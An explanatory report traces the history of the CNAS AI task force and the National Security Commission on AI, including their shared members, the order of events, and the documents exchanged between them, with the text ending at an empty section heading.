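# The CNAS Task Force on AI and National Security and Its Links to the National Security Commission on AI

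## The two bodies and how they began

In 2018, two groups in Washington began studying what artificial intelligence (AI) means for US national security. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a private defense and foreign policy think tank, launched its Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security in March. In August, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary federal body, through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets US defense policy. The commission closed in October 2021 and the task force in 2023. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Andrew Moore, a computer scientist, were the task force's first co-chairs. Both also served on the commission, Work as vice chair.

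Nobody has documented a formal link between the two bodies, so any claim that the think tank's project shaped the federal one, or gave rise to it, needs evidence beyond that overlap. The dates are enough to settle whether the task force's work led Congress to create the commission.

### The task force

CNAS (2018) announced the task force on March 15, 2018. Moore was then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, and Work was a senior counselor at CNAS. The executive director was Paul Scharre, a CNAS senior fellow who had led the Pentagon group that drafted its policy on autonomous weapons. The research director was Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania. Fourteen other members came from defense and technology firms, universities and former government posts. They included the former Pentagon official Michèle Flournoy, Terah Lyons of the Partnership on AI, and Shivon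 Zilis of Neuralink and OpenAI. The task force was part of a larger CNAS program, the Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative, which had begun about a year earlier.

At a press briefing on the day of the launch, which CNAS's *Transcript* (2018) records in full, Scharre listed five aims:

1. Keep the United States a global leader in AI research and a hub of innovation, partly through science and engineering education.
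2. Equip the federal government to use AI, with the contracting methods, tools and staff it would need to draw on the work of American companies.
3. Prepare for malicious uses. His examples were Russian bots that spread disinformation on Twitter and the small homemade drones that the Islamic State had armed with explosives.
4. Ensure that American uses of AI for national security are safe, responsible, robust and transparent, and that they comply with the laws of war abroad and with privacy law at home.
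5. Protect national competitiveness while AI changes the economy and the nature of work.

Work said the members would think these matters through over the following 18 months, but the project lasted far longer. CNAS's web page, *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, lists the project's years of operation as 2018 to 2023.

A reporter from Defense News asked what the group would produce. Scharre said that CNAS planned a series of its own research reports, which the task force would help to inform, but that it was still undecided whether the members would write anything together. He said think tank task forces do not necessarily ask everyone to sign a list of consensus recommendations, and that CNAS had deliberately picked people with diverse views. Work was keener on a joint result and said he hoped the group would eventually make some recommendations. By January 2020,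 the wider project had produced six reports on AI, according to Scharre in CNAS's *Transcript from U.S. AI Strategy Event* (2020). Task force members contributed to the latest, "The American AI Century".

This way of working complicates any later comparison with the commission. A CNAS report may reflect what task force members said in discussion, but its arguments are those of the people who wrote it, and serving on the task force does not prove that a member agreed with them.

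The task force's funding is harder to establish than its membership. SparkCognition, an AI company in Austin, Texas, joined CNAS in the project. Its founder, Amir Husain, called the arrangement a partnership, spoke at the briefing and was a member of the task force. He told the reporters that his company was doing AI work for the Air Force, which gave it a commercial stake in how the Pentagon buys such systems. The launch release gives no figure for the company's contribution.

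CNAS drew its general income from industry, foundations and government. InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, a profile on an advocacy site, lists the arms maker Northrop Grumman and the State Department among the donors of at least $500,000 in fiscal year 2020, and two Pentagon offices among those that gave between $250,000 and $499,999. Some foundations also funded AI work specifically. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Center for a New American Security* (2018) describes a two-year grant, dated September 2018, for a project on AI and international security, and Open Philanthropy (2020) recommended $116,744 for Scharre's projects on AI and security. These grants paid for research related to the task force's work, but their descriptions do not mention the task force. Although CNAS had financial ties to the government it advised, it was private, and its task force had no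 legal mandate and no duty to report to anyone outside CNAS.

### The commission

The commission's authority came from section 1051 of the defense act for fiscal year 2019. Congress told it to consider how the United States could advance AI, machine learning and related technologies to meet its national security and defense needs. NSCAI's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a set of internal slides and biographies, reproduces the ten topics that the law assigned:

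- American competitiveness in AI
- ways to keep a technological advantage
- international trends, including foreign investment
- support for basic and advanced research
- education and recruitment of talent
- the risks of military use, including the laws of war and the danger of escalation
- ethics
- data standards and the sharing of training data
- the future evolution of AI and ways to manage it
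- anything else the commission judged relevant to the common defense

The commission was an independent body within the executive branch that reported to the president and Congress. It had public funding from the start, which Edwards (2018) put at $10 million for fiscal year 2019 in *FY 2019 NDAA to Authorize $10M for AI National Security Commission*.

Under the law, 14 officials appointed the 15 members. Inside Defense reported that the Defense Department chose Moore and William Mark of SRI International, a research institute, and that the Commerce Department chose Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist who had founded In-Q-Tel, the investment fund backed by the CIA. The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on six congressional committees each appointed one of the other twelve.

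| Committee | Republican's choice | Democrat's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Armed Services | Katharina McFarland, former Pentagon acquisition official | Robert Work |
| House Armed Services | Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google | Eric Horvitz, Microsoft |
| Senate Intelligence | Jason Matheny, former head of the intelligence agencies' research arm | Chris Darby, In-Q-Tel |
| House Intelligence | Safra Catz, Oracle | Steve Chien, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory |
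| Senate Commerce | José-Marie Griffiths, Dakota State University | Ken Ford, Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition |
| House Energy and Commerce | Andy Jassy, Amazon Web Services | Mignon Clyburn, former telecommunications regulator |

Senator Mark Warner first named a fellow senator, Martin Heinrich, to the commission, but chose Darby after the Senate Ethics Committee advised that Heinrich could not serve. Schmidt became the commission's chair.

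No single office controlled the commission's membership, and CNAS had no formal role in selecting members. Two people from the same think tank project could therefore be appointed through separate routes, as Work and Moore were.

The commission soon fell behind the schedule set by law. C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* reported that the law required a first report by February 2019, annual reports in August 2019 and August 2020, and an end to the work by October 2020. But the commission began work only in the spring of 2019, according to NSCAI's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Final Report*. Brody reported that its initial report, released in July 2019, described four working groups that would gather findings for a fuller document in the fall. That document, the interim report, appeared in November 2019. The commission released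 a second interim report in October 2020, and between the two it issued quarterly memorandums and a series of papers on the COVID-19 pandemic. It published its final report, with 16 chapters, in March 2021.

By then the commission was past its original end date. One reason, according to *Highlights FY20 National Defense Authorization Act* from Senator Martin Heinrich's office, was that the Senate Armed Services Committee had adopted his amendment to make up for time the commission lost to a government shutdown.

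The commission was also subject to the laws on open records and open meetings, while CNAS, as a private organization, was not. A federal court ruled in 2019 and 2020 that these laws applied to the commission, in a suit brought by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group seeking its records. The commission says it went on to release more than 2,500 pages in response to records requests and that it held five public plenary sessions. A document that reached the commission from the task force therefore has a fair chance of becoming public, while a conversation inside CNAS does not.

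### The order of events

CNAS launched its task force on March 15, 2018. Five days later, Rep. Elise Stefanik introduced a bill to create a commission on AI. Stefanik, a New York Republican, chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee that oversees emerging military technology.

Some of Work's remarks at that launch sound, in hindsight, like a forecast. He favored a national AI agency. When a Congressional Quarterly reporter asked what a response on the scale of the space race would take, he said the push had to start at the White House, perhaps in its science office or through "a special task force or commission" that the president would put together. He also wanted help from Congress, either from a caucus or from a member willing to lead. Six days later, Federal Times printed some of these remarks directly below its account of Stefanik's bill in *New bill would prepare US for artificial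 intelligence threat* (2018). Aaron Mehta, one of the two reporters on the story, had attended the CNAS launch. The article presents the bill as in line with calls from specialists in military AI, but does not say that Work or the task force inspired it.

Five days is too short for that. The task force had only just been announced and had published nothing, while Stefanik's bill was already complete. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018) set out ten topics for review, a formula for appointing 11 members, a $10 million limit on funds, deadlines for reports, a closing date and a five-part definition of AI. Drafting such a bill normally takes weeks. The bill also differed from what Work had described. He had in mind a body that the president would assemble, but Stefanik's bill let the leaders of the armed services committees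 appoint eight of the 11 members and the secretary of defense appoint the other three. She also did not propose a national AI agency, although the commission was to advise on how to organize the government for AI. Work's appeal to Congress on March 15 contained no sign that he knew a bill was days away.

Stefanik had announced her intentions before the task force existed. In a Washington Times op-ed dated January 28, 2018, she wrote that she would take what her subcommittee had learned and "translate this into action" in the coming weeks. She called for national strategies on several technologies, including AI. Her bill followed about seven weeks later.

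However, part of what the subcommittee had learned came from CNAS. The op-ed refers to a hearing on Chinese technology held a few weeks earlier, where Scharre was one of three witnesses. The hearing took place on January 9, 2018, and its published record, the House Armed Services Committee's *China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies* (2019), is the best evidence of earlier contact between CNAS and Stefanik. She asked Scharre what policymakers should do to compete with China. He recommended education and the recruitment of foreign talent, tighter controls on exports and foreign investment, and changes to how the Pentagon buys technology. He told other members that he was worried about the lack of White House leadership on science policy and that an AI center in the Defense Department made sense. He did not propose a commission. In closing, Stefanik said the subcommittee would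 keep working on the topic as it developed the coming defense act.

Three weeks later Scharre also testified to the full committee, according to CNAS's *Testimony before the House Armed Services Committee* (2018). Stefanik was a member, though the hearing was about the US military's readiness for future war in general.

This contact supports only the modest claim that CNAS was among those Stefanik heard from while she was forming her view. The other two witnesses on January 9, from the Heritage Foundation and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described the same Chinese challenge, and one of them, William Carter, called outright for a national security technology strategy, so it is impossible to separate Scharre's effect from theirs. CNAS and Stefanik's staff may also have talked privately, since CNAS must have been recruiting members for some time before March 15, but the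 public documents record no such talks. In its funding statement, attached to Scharre's January 9 testimony, CNAS says that it does no lobbying.

For the same reason, the similarity between the two agendas is weak evidence. Scharre's five aims and Stefanik's ten topics both cover competitiveness, talent and the laws of war, but these concerns were common in the field. C4ISRNET remarked that the national security community had been discussing all of the commission's topics for months or years.

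The main features of section 1051 come from either Stefanik's draft or a Senate bill. Senators Catherine Cortez Masto and Joni Ernst introduced their own version on May 9 (Office of Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, *Cortez Masto, Ernst Introduce Bill to Prepare U.S. for Advances*, 2018). The U.S. Senate's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018) raised the number of seats to 15 and brought in the Commerce Department and the commerce and intelligence committees, a division of seats that the final law kept. The final list of topics stayed close to Stefanik's, but the Senate bill's item on the evolution of AI replaced one of hers, on measures to protect the privacy and security of data.

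Stefanik's bill became law only as part of the defense act. She had said from the outset that she would try to fold it into that act, as the Washington Examiner reported in *House lawmaker pitches new AI commission to brief Trump* (2018). President Trump signed the act on August 13, 2018, at Fort Drum, in her district. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) named her as the key lawmaker behind the provision.

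| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 9, 2018 | Scharre testifies before Stefanik's subcommittee |
| March 15, 2018 | CNAS launches the task force |
| March 20, 2018 | Stefanik introduces her bill for a commission |
| May 9, 2018 | Cortez Masto and Ernst introduce the Senate version |
| August 13, 2018 | The defense act becomes law and creates the commission |
| November 13, 2018 | Deadline for appointments to the commission |
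| Spring 2019 | The commission begins work |
| July 2019 | Commission's initial report |
| November 2019 | Commission's interim report |
| December 2019 | CNAS publishes "The American AI Century" |
| March 2021 | Commission's final report |
| October 1, 2021 | The commission closes |
| 2023 | The task force ends |

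## People who served on both bodies

Work and Moore held only two of the commission's 15 seats, and CNAS's founding roster listed 21 people, including researchers. But both men held leading positions, so they could have had more influence than two members usually would.

### Robert Work

Work had ties to CNAS before the task force existed. He retired from the Marine Corps as a colonel in 2001, after 27 years, and became undersecretary of the Navy in 2009. According to *Robert Work*, a biography from the National Defense Industrial Association, he left that post in March 2013 to become chief executive of CNAS. He stayed there until May 2014, when he became deputy secretary of defense.

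During that year at CNAS, Work hired Scharre. At a January 2020 event that CNAS transcribed, Work called this "one of the smartest things I did." He also co-wrote *Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*, which Scharre described at the same event as a forward-thinking call to adapt to the technology. Both men had therefore been thinking about AI and robotics in war for about four years when the task force began.

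As deputy secretary, Work ran the Pentagon's daily business. He launched the Third Offset Strategy, an effort to use new technology to restore the US lead over rival powers in conventional warfare. He also founded Project Maven, which applied AI to drone video and was one of the Pentagon's first serious attempts to use machine learning. He left in July 2017. On September 6, CNAS (2017) announced his return as a senior fellow, and six months later he was co-chair of the task force.

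Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, chose Work for the commission in the fall of 2018. In August 2021, six weeks before the commission closed, CNAS (2021) still listed Work as co-chair of the task force, so he held both positions for nearly all of the commission's existence.

Work also had a connection to the commission's staff from outside CNAS. The commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, had worked for him at the Pentagon for three years and was "instrumental in planning and executing the Third Offset Strategy," according to Potomac Officers Club's *Yll Bajraktari*. In September 2019 the commission's working group on military uses of AI received a briefing on the strategy, but Work was not among the commissioners present.

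This makes Work's influence hard to trace back to the task force. An idea of his in a commission report could have come from discussions at CNAS, but it could also have come from his years in government, through him or a former aide.

### Andrew Moore

Moore was a professor of computer science and robotics at Carnegie Mellon before he left in 2006 to start Google's engineering office in Pittsburgh. He returned to the university as dean in 2014, according to biographies that NSCAI compiled in December 2018. Defense Secretary James Mattis chose him for the commission. Moore stepped down as dean in December 2018 and took over Google Cloud's AI division in January 2019, Inside Defense reported. The commission first met that March, so Moore did all of his work there after leaving the university post he held when CNAS recruited him.

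On the commission, he chaired the working group on keeping the US lead in AI research. NSCAI's *Working Group on Maintaining Global Leadership in AI Research* (2020), a set of meeting summaries released after a lawsuit, describes the group's second meeting, held at the Pentagon on June 28, 2019. Moore, Schmidt and Horvitz attended. They discussed government spending on AI research and learned that agencies had trouble counting it, partly because the Defense Department did not consider systems already in use to be AI. They also heard that the National Science Foundation had funded $165 million of computing research proposals in 2018 but turned down another $190 million that its reviewers had rated highly.

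The three commissioners agreed that the American advantage in AI research was at risk sooner than people appreciated. They blamed rapid Chinese progress, limits on federal funding for basic research, and problems in developing and keeping talent. The government blacked out several of their other conclusions before releasing the summary, so readers can't see everything the group concluded, let alone what Moore himself argued.

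Moore's part in the task force is even less clear. He missed the launch briefing, and the date he left is unknown. MeriTalk's *CNAS AI Task Force Announces New Member*, which is undated, reported that Sarah Sewall of In-Q-Tel had joined as an ordinary member. By August 2021 she was co-chair with Work, and Moore was no longer on the roster. He could have held both roles for any period up to two years and nine months.

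### Why officials chose them

The officials who appointed Work and Moore said little publicly about why they chose them, and the Pentagon declined to comment on the commission's membership when Inside Defense asked. The reasons for the appointments have to be inferred from the circumstances.

Work was an obvious choice for Reed, whose committee oversees the Pentagon. Work had run the Pentagon's daily operations under presidents of both parties until the previous year, and he had started its best-known AI project. His eight months as co-chair of the CNAS task force added little to his standing by comparison.

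The reason for Moore's appointment is less obvious, since he was a computer scientist with no comparable career in the Pentagon. But Mattis's other choice, William Mark, also led a large computing research organization and was not on the task force. The Pentagon seems to have wanted people who had managed AI research, and Moore, as dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, met that description regardless of his work with CNAS.

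Work could still have recommended Moore to Mattis privately. He had been Mattis's deputy for the first half of 2017, and he and Moore were co-chairing a project by the time Mattis made his choice. No public document shows such a recommendation, and Mattis had other ways to hear of Moore.

The two men's earlier reputations therefore better explain why they served on both bodies. CNAS and the appointing officials were looking for similar people and had few to choose from. The other 13 commissioners were appointed without having served on the task force, and none of the other 19 people on the task force's founding roster joined the commission. If task force membership had been a strong qualification in itself, more of its members would probably have been appointed.

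### Other people who moved between the two

José-Marie Griffiths was the third person to sit on both bodies, but unlike the other two, she served on the commission first. Senator John Thune had chosen her for the commission, where she led the team on the government's AI workforce, according to the chair of a U.S. House hearing who introduced her. CNAS announced her as a new task force member on August 19, 2021, five months after the commission published its final report, so she could only have carried ideas from the commission to the task force.

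Other task force members went into government without serving on the commission. Lynne Parker, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee and a founding member, moved to the White House to work on AI policy. By November 2023 she had returned to the university and joined a new CNAS forum on AI governance, whose members, according to CNAS (2023), also included Work, Sewall and Scharre. Horowitz, the task force's research director, later became a deputy assistant secretary of defense, and its researcher Greg Allen became director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

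Brendan McCord, another of the researchers, worked for the government while he held a CNAS title. CNAS's *Brendan McCord* describes him as an adjunct fellow who was head of machine learning at the Pentagon's innovation unit in Silicon Valley, where he supported Project Maven. People like Parker and McCord had several ways to reach policymakers, and the commission was not the most direct of them.

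None of the more than 40 employees and 23 interns on NSCAI's *Staff List*, published with the final report, appears on the CNAS task force rosters of 2018 or 2021.

But the same document thanks about 60 "outside contributors," and five of them were on the task force's founding roster: Scharre, Horowitz, McCord, the researcher Elsa Kania, and Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University. A sixth contributor, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan, joined the task force in 2021.

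| Person | Role on the task force | Role on the commission |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Work | Co-chair from March 2018 | Vice chair |
| Andrew Moore | Co-chair from March 2018, gone by August 2021 | Member, chair of the research group |
| José-Marie Griffiths | Member from August 2021 | Member, chair of the workforce group |
| Paul Scharre | Executive director, later a member | Outside contributor |
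| Michael Horowitz | Research director, later a member | Outside contributor |
| Kathleen Fisher | Member from March 2018 | Outside contributor |
| Elsa Kania | Researcher | Outside contributor |
| Brendan McCord | Researcher | Outside contributor |
| Jack Shanahan | Member from August 2021 | Outside contributor |

Including Work and Moore, seven of the 21 people on the founding roster had some part in the commission. This is stronger evidence of a connection than the two shared commissioners alone, because Scharre and Horowitz directed the task force's work and research. The commission credited the contributors' "hard work" for the finished report, which suggests that the acknowledgment was more than a courtesy.

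The list does not specify what any of them did, and one might have drafted part of a chapter while another commented on a few pages. The five made up less than a tenth of the list, and the commission could have wanted each of them for their expertise alone. The list shows that the commission got help from people at the center of the task force, but not that it adopted their views.

### Corporate ties and a narrow circle

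The commission drew criticism within days of its first meeting. The Washington Times (2019) reported that Democrats were leading it, citing Schmidt's role as a major donor and informal adviser to President Obama and Work's service in Obama's Pentagon. The newspaper also cited Bajraktari's time on Obama's National Security Council staff.

The charge of partisanship was not very strong. Mac Thornberry, a Republican, had chosen Schmidt for the commission. Work had stayed on as deputy secretary for the first months of the Trump administration, and Bajraktari had been chief of staff to H. R. McMaster, Trump's second national security adviser.

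Commissioners' commercial interests were a more serious problem. Schmidt was still a technical adviser to Alphabet, Google's parent company. When Catz of Oracle and Jassy of Amazon joined the commission, their companies were fighting in court over a large Pentagon cloud contract. Louie sat on technical advisory boards at Google and Lockheed Martin.

The shared members had such ties too. All three commissioners at the June 2019 meeting of Moore's working group were current or former executives of Google or Microsoft. They discussed federal spending on AI research, which helps train the people both companies hire. Work sat on the board of the arms maker Raytheon and advised Govini, a data company that serves the government, according to CNAS's *Robert O. Work*. He is also a principal at the consulting firm WestExec Advisors, where his fellow task force member Flournoy worked, according to the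 firm's *Robert O. Work*.

In October 2022, after the commission had closed, CNBC reported that Schmidt had helped write AI laws in Washington without publicly disclosing his investments in AI start-ups.

The main defense of these appointments is that expertise was scarce. In September 2019, the commission's workforce group described a "land rush for AI talent" and concluded that the government was unlikely to compete on pay. If most of the leading specialists worked for technology companies, a commission without them would have known much less about its subject. Commissioners also had to disclose their financial interests, and a senior staff member was responsible for ensuring that the commission followed the federal law on advisory committees.

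This is a good reason to consult people from industry, but a weaker one to give them votes, since the commission could have heard from Amazon and Oracle as witnesses. Disclosure to government ethics officials also does little to help outsiders judge a recommendation for themselves. Still, none of this criticism showed that Work or Moore had steered a recommendation toward a company, and their corporate ties alone cannot prove it.

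Any agreement between the two bodies also deserves less weight because their members came from such a narrow circle. People from the same few companies and former government offices were likely to reach similar conclusions, even without talking to each other. The task force had members from BAE Systems and Cisco at the start, and by 2021 it had added people from Google, OpenAI, Lockheed Martin and the contractor Booz Allen. Sewall worked at In-Q-Tel, which Louie had founded and Darby headed when he joined the commission.

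### After the commission

The two groups were most closely linked after the commission had finished. On October 5, 2021, four days after it closed, Schmidt launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private body to continue advising on AI and extend the work to other technologies. It is a subsidiary of one of Schmidt's foundations, according to SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021). Its board at launch included Work, Flournoy and Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser. Thornberry, the congressman who had appointed Schmidt to the commission, is now also on the board.

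Much of the commission's staff also moved to SCSP. Bajraktari became its president, and SCSP's *Who We Are* shows that the other four members of the commission's executive staff took jobs there. Martijn Rasser, the task force's executive director from August 2021, is now an SCSP vice president. Griffiths, Parker and Shanahan are among SCSP's current and former expert advisers.

People from the task force and the commission worked together at SCSP, but it came too late to have affected the commission's reports. It is better evidence of how well these people knew each other by 2021 than of what one group had taught the other.

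As of 2026, Work remains an SCSP board member and a senior counselor and fellow at CNAS. While at Google, Moore joined a federal task force on shared computing and data for AI researchers (MediaPost, *Google Cloud Chief Joins Federal Task Force Researching AI*). He then founded Lovelace AI, whose software organizes large collections of data so that AI agents can search them and cite their sources (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company is starting with customers in finance and defense, and McMaster is one of its advisers. Moore also became the first adviser on AI, robotics and cloud computing to US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East (Potomac Officers Club, *Lovelace AI Founder Andrew Moore to Assist US Central Command*).

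Andrew Moore, the task force's former co-chair, shares his name with a former diplomat who is Schmidt's chief of staff and whom CNAS (2024) appointed as an adjunct fellow. SCSP lists an Andrew Moore among its advisers without specifying which one, so the listing is not evidence that the former co-chair works with SCSP.

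## Documents and meetings that connected them

The commission held all its meetings in private during its first year. Most of the evidence of its contact with CNAS comes from documents it released after the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued it. These documents show that Scharre, the task force's executive director, also had a role in one of the commission's working groups and sent the commission a draft of "The American AI Century" three months before CNAS published it.

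### The lawsuit

EPIC requested the commission's records from the Defense Department in February 2019 and from the commission itself on September 11. Neither produced any, and EPIC sued on September 27 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal agencies' records. The government answered that the commission was not an agency because it had no substantial authority of its own.

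Judge McFadden rejected this argument in December 2019 in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. Congress had set up the commission as an "independent establishment" in the executive branch, and the records law covers any establishment in that branch. The same defense act explicitly exempted another temporary body it created, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, from the records law. Congress therefore knew how to write such an exemption but had not written one for the AI commission.

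The commission began handing over documents in January 2020 and had made 14 releases by the end of February 2021, according to EPIC. On June 1, 2020, McFadden ruled that the commission was subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act as well as the Freedom of Information Act. The government had argued that one body could not fall under both laws. McFadden found them complementary, because the Freedom of Information Act required the commission to produce existing records on request, while the Federal Advisory Committee Act required it to announce future meetings and open them to the public.

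That second ruling came too late to open any of the 2019 meetings. The releases also have large gaps, because agencies may withhold personal details, internal deliberations and confidential business information. The commission used all three exemptions on papers that involve CNAS. Its later releases include email files from five commissioners, including Moore and Schmidt, but EPIC's catalog lists none for Work, the commissioner with the closest ties to CNAS.

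### Scharre's role in a working group

The commission thanked Scharre in its final report as an outside contributor but did not explain what he had done. An agenda for May 7, 2019, in NSCAI's *Working Group Agendas* (2020), shows part of his role. It lists him and Nadia Schadlow, the former deputy national security adviser, as "expert leads" of the working group on international cooperation and competitiveness. The group's commissioners were Jason Matheny, who chaired it, Chris Darby and Gilman Louie. The commissioners planned to spend the day at the Pentagon studying how China was using diplomacy, economic pressure and espionage to get ahead in AI, and what the US government should change in response.

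CNAS was prominent in the program. Greg Allen gave the only briefing not marked classified, a lunchtime talk on how China was creating the conditions at home for dominance in AI. The agenda lists him with both CNAS and the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and it includes his CNAS paper "Understanding China's AI Strategy" as advance reading. In the afternoon, Scharre was one of three speakers in a classified session on how the government could stay competitive with China. The reading for that session was his *Foreign Affairs* article on the dangers of an AI arms race.

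The agenda shows that the commission's staff were steering commissioners toward work by CNAS researchers about eight weeks after the commission first met. It is only a plan, so it does not prove that everyone listed spoke or that the commissioners did the reading.

Scharre's named position in the commission's work also qualifies the statement that the two bodies had no formal link. However, the agenda does not describe him as a representative of the task force, and no public document shows an agreement between the commission and CNAS. He seems to have held the position as an individual expert.

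How long he kept it is unclear. The agenda for the group's next meeting, on June 20, lists no outside experts and assigns the opening remarks to a staff member and Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director. But Scharre was still getting the group's draft agendas in August.

These papers also show that Moore's working group on AI research planned to open its June 28 meeting with a briefing on federal investment from Lynne Parker, a founding member of the task force. By then she was the assistant director for AI at the White House science office, so the group had an obvious reason, unrelated to CNAS, to invite her.

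### The September 2019 draft

On September 11, 2019, Scharre emailed a draft of a forthcoming CNAS report on AI. He wrote that he saw "a lot of overlap" with the commission's work, offered to answer questions and said that "as always" he welcomed feedback. Bajraktari forwarded the message to staff seven minutes later, too soon to have read the attachment. The copy that NSCAI (2020) released shows no comment from him.

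The government blacked out the names of Scharre's recipients. He addressed the email to "All" in a thread that a director of research on the commission's staff had started in August with a message to "Jason, Gilman, and Chris." These are the first names of the three commissioners in his working group, so they probably received the draft directly.

The thread was about the group's September 16 meeting, which was to deal mostly with export controls and foreign investment screening. CNAS's published report includes proposals on export controls. If the draft did too, it arrived five days before the commissioners were due to discuss the subject.

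NSCAI's *Vaughn Index* for the commission's seventh release confirms that Scharre's attachment was a draft of "The American AI Century." A Vaughn index is a list the government gives the other side in a public records lawsuit, showing what it has withheld and why. This one has an entry for a 50-page draft with the same file name as the attachment. The commission withheld all 50 pages as closely held commercial information.

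NSCAI's *Vaughn Index* (2020), which covers the release that contained the email, describes the blacked-out part of the thread as a discussion among commissioners, staff and "special government employees," a term for people who work for the government temporarily or part-time. Scharre may have been one of them, which would have made him a temporary federal employee while he worked at CNAS. But the index does not name anyone, and the term could refer to other people on the thread.

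The email and the index entry together show who sent the draft, when he sent it, and that the commission's most senior staff member had it. They do not show that anyone read it, replied to it, or changed the commission's work because of it.

The commission published its interim report on November 4, less than eight weeks later, and some of the preparation was well advanced when the draft arrived. On September 9, the workforce group was due to agree on a draft list of recommendations, with Work among the listed attendees, according to NSCAI's *Working Group Materials* (2020). Staff had drafted a 54-page memo for Moore's group on American leadership in AI research, dated the same day as Scharre's email. The commission says staff used this memo for the interim report. The paper had arrived too recently to have much influence on either document, although earlier conversations with Scharre could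 have affected both.

CNAS had more room to influence other parts of the commission's work. The workforce group had not yet decided when its staff would turn to immigration and education, and CNAS was about to publish proposals on both. On September 25, two weeks after the email, staff had a 46-page memo on international cooperation, the subject of Scharre's working group, but that memo was already under way in August, when the email to the three commissioners mentioned it as forthcoming. It is still the best place to look for traces of the CNAS draft, but the commission withheld it in full.

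### From draft to published report

CNAS released the finished report, *The American AI Century*, on December 17, 2019. The report's web page lists six authors: Martijn Rasser, Megan Lamberth, Ainikki Riikonen, Chelsea Guo, Michael Horowitz and Scharre. Guo had been an intern at CNAS. Scharre, Horowitz and later Rasser directed the task force's work.

The other members of the task force did not sign the report, and their role in it is hard to determine. At the launch event in January, Scharre thanked them for contributing and said they had deliberated on many of the report's topics and helped inform CNAS's thinking on them. He did not connect any member with a particular recommendation.

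Work wrote the foreword while he was vice chair of the commission. He praised the report's "bias for action" and urged American leaders to read, consider and implement its recommendations. He did not mention the commission or suggest that he was speaking for it. Still, one of the commission's two leaders had publicly backed a full set of proposals more than 14 months before the commission published its own.

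The text changed between September and December. The published version discusses the commission's interim report and the ethics principles that the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, proposed in October. Neither existed when Scharre sent the draft, so CNAS kept revising for at least another seven weeks. Some of the revisions may have come from the feedback that Scharre invited, but no released document contains any of that feedback.

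The commission also influenced CNAS's published work. The introduction to "The American AI Century" describes the five lines of effort in the commission's interim report: research, national security uses, talent, protection of American technology and international cooperation. CNAS presents its own recommendations as next steps toward the government's vision for AI. But it gives the commission no special status, citing a White House executive order and a federal research plan in the same way.

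CNAS had drafted 50 pages before the commission's interim report appeared in November. Its December publication was therefore not simply a response to the problems the commission had set out, as the publication dates alone might suggest.

### The January 2020 event

CNAS presented the report publicly on January 10, 2020. Rasser moderated a panel with Work, Parker and Olivia Zetter, a director of research and analysis at the commission. By then, Parker was deputy chief technology officer of the United States.

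In his opening remarks, Work explained why the two reports differed so much. The commission had "specifically decided not to have a lot of recommendations" in its interim report, he said, because it would present its final report in March 2021 to whichever administration was then in office. CNAS had concentrated on recommendations so that conversations with Congress could start. He attributed the CNAS report to both the task force and the think tank's technology program, and called its title "completely in line" with the commission's approach. He also spoke of "a lot of interaction" among the commission, Scharre's team and the White House, according to CNAS's published transcript.

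Work's statement is the most direct public account of contact between the two bodies, and he was in a position to know. But he named no meeting, document or subject, and he did not say that the two bodies had planned for one to hold back its recommendations while the other published. He was also praising a report for which he had written the foreword. His mention of the White House makes the contact sound more like regular talk among everyone in Washington working on AI policy than a private channel between CNAS and the commission.

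Work's two roles overlapped when he answered a question about China in January 2020. He said the commissioners were still in "a heated debate" over how far the United States should separate its AI research from China's, then called the CNAS recommendations "a very, very good step." The vice chair was thus recommending CNAS's answers to a question his own commission had yet to settle. His remarks are good evidence of his own view, but some of the other commissioners may have disagreed with him.

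Zetter said it was encouraging to see so much alignment between the commission's first assessment, the CNAS report and the administration's AI policy. She went through the interim report's principles without crediting any of them to CNAS. Parker saw "so much synergy" between the report and the administration's work, but she was more guarded about CNAS's proposal that the government spend $25 billion a year on AI research by 2025. She said the government first needed to know what it was already spending, and that a year earlier it had not known.

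Nobody on the panel mentioned that the commission had received a draft of the report four months before.

### CNAS among the commission's other sources

CNAS was one of many organizations the commission heard from. By late September 2019 the commission had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings, according to the complaint McFadden cited. The two sessions with Allen and Scharre in May were a small part of that. For its June meeting, Scharre's working group arranged speakers from the State Department, the Japanese, British and Australian embassies and the European Union's mission in Washington.

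Staff also circulated many other readings. On the day they received the CNAS draft, they shared an essay about the digital revolution by the National Security Agency's general counsel.

Counting briefings understates Scharre's access to the commission. A briefer might see the commissioners only once, but Scharre was due to welcome them to a meeting in May, saw their draft agendas in the summer, and could send them an unpublished report in September with an offer to discuss it. Probably few think tanks had this much access, although some of the commission's other outside experts may have been just as close to it.

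The commission's staff kept a spreadsheet of their dealings with outside organizations. By July 1, 2019, less than four months after the commission's first meeting, it was 33 pages long. The spreadsheet could settle how close CNAS was to the commission compared with other organizations, but NSCAI's *Vaughn Index* (2020) lists it as withheld in full.

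## Where their recommendations agree and differ

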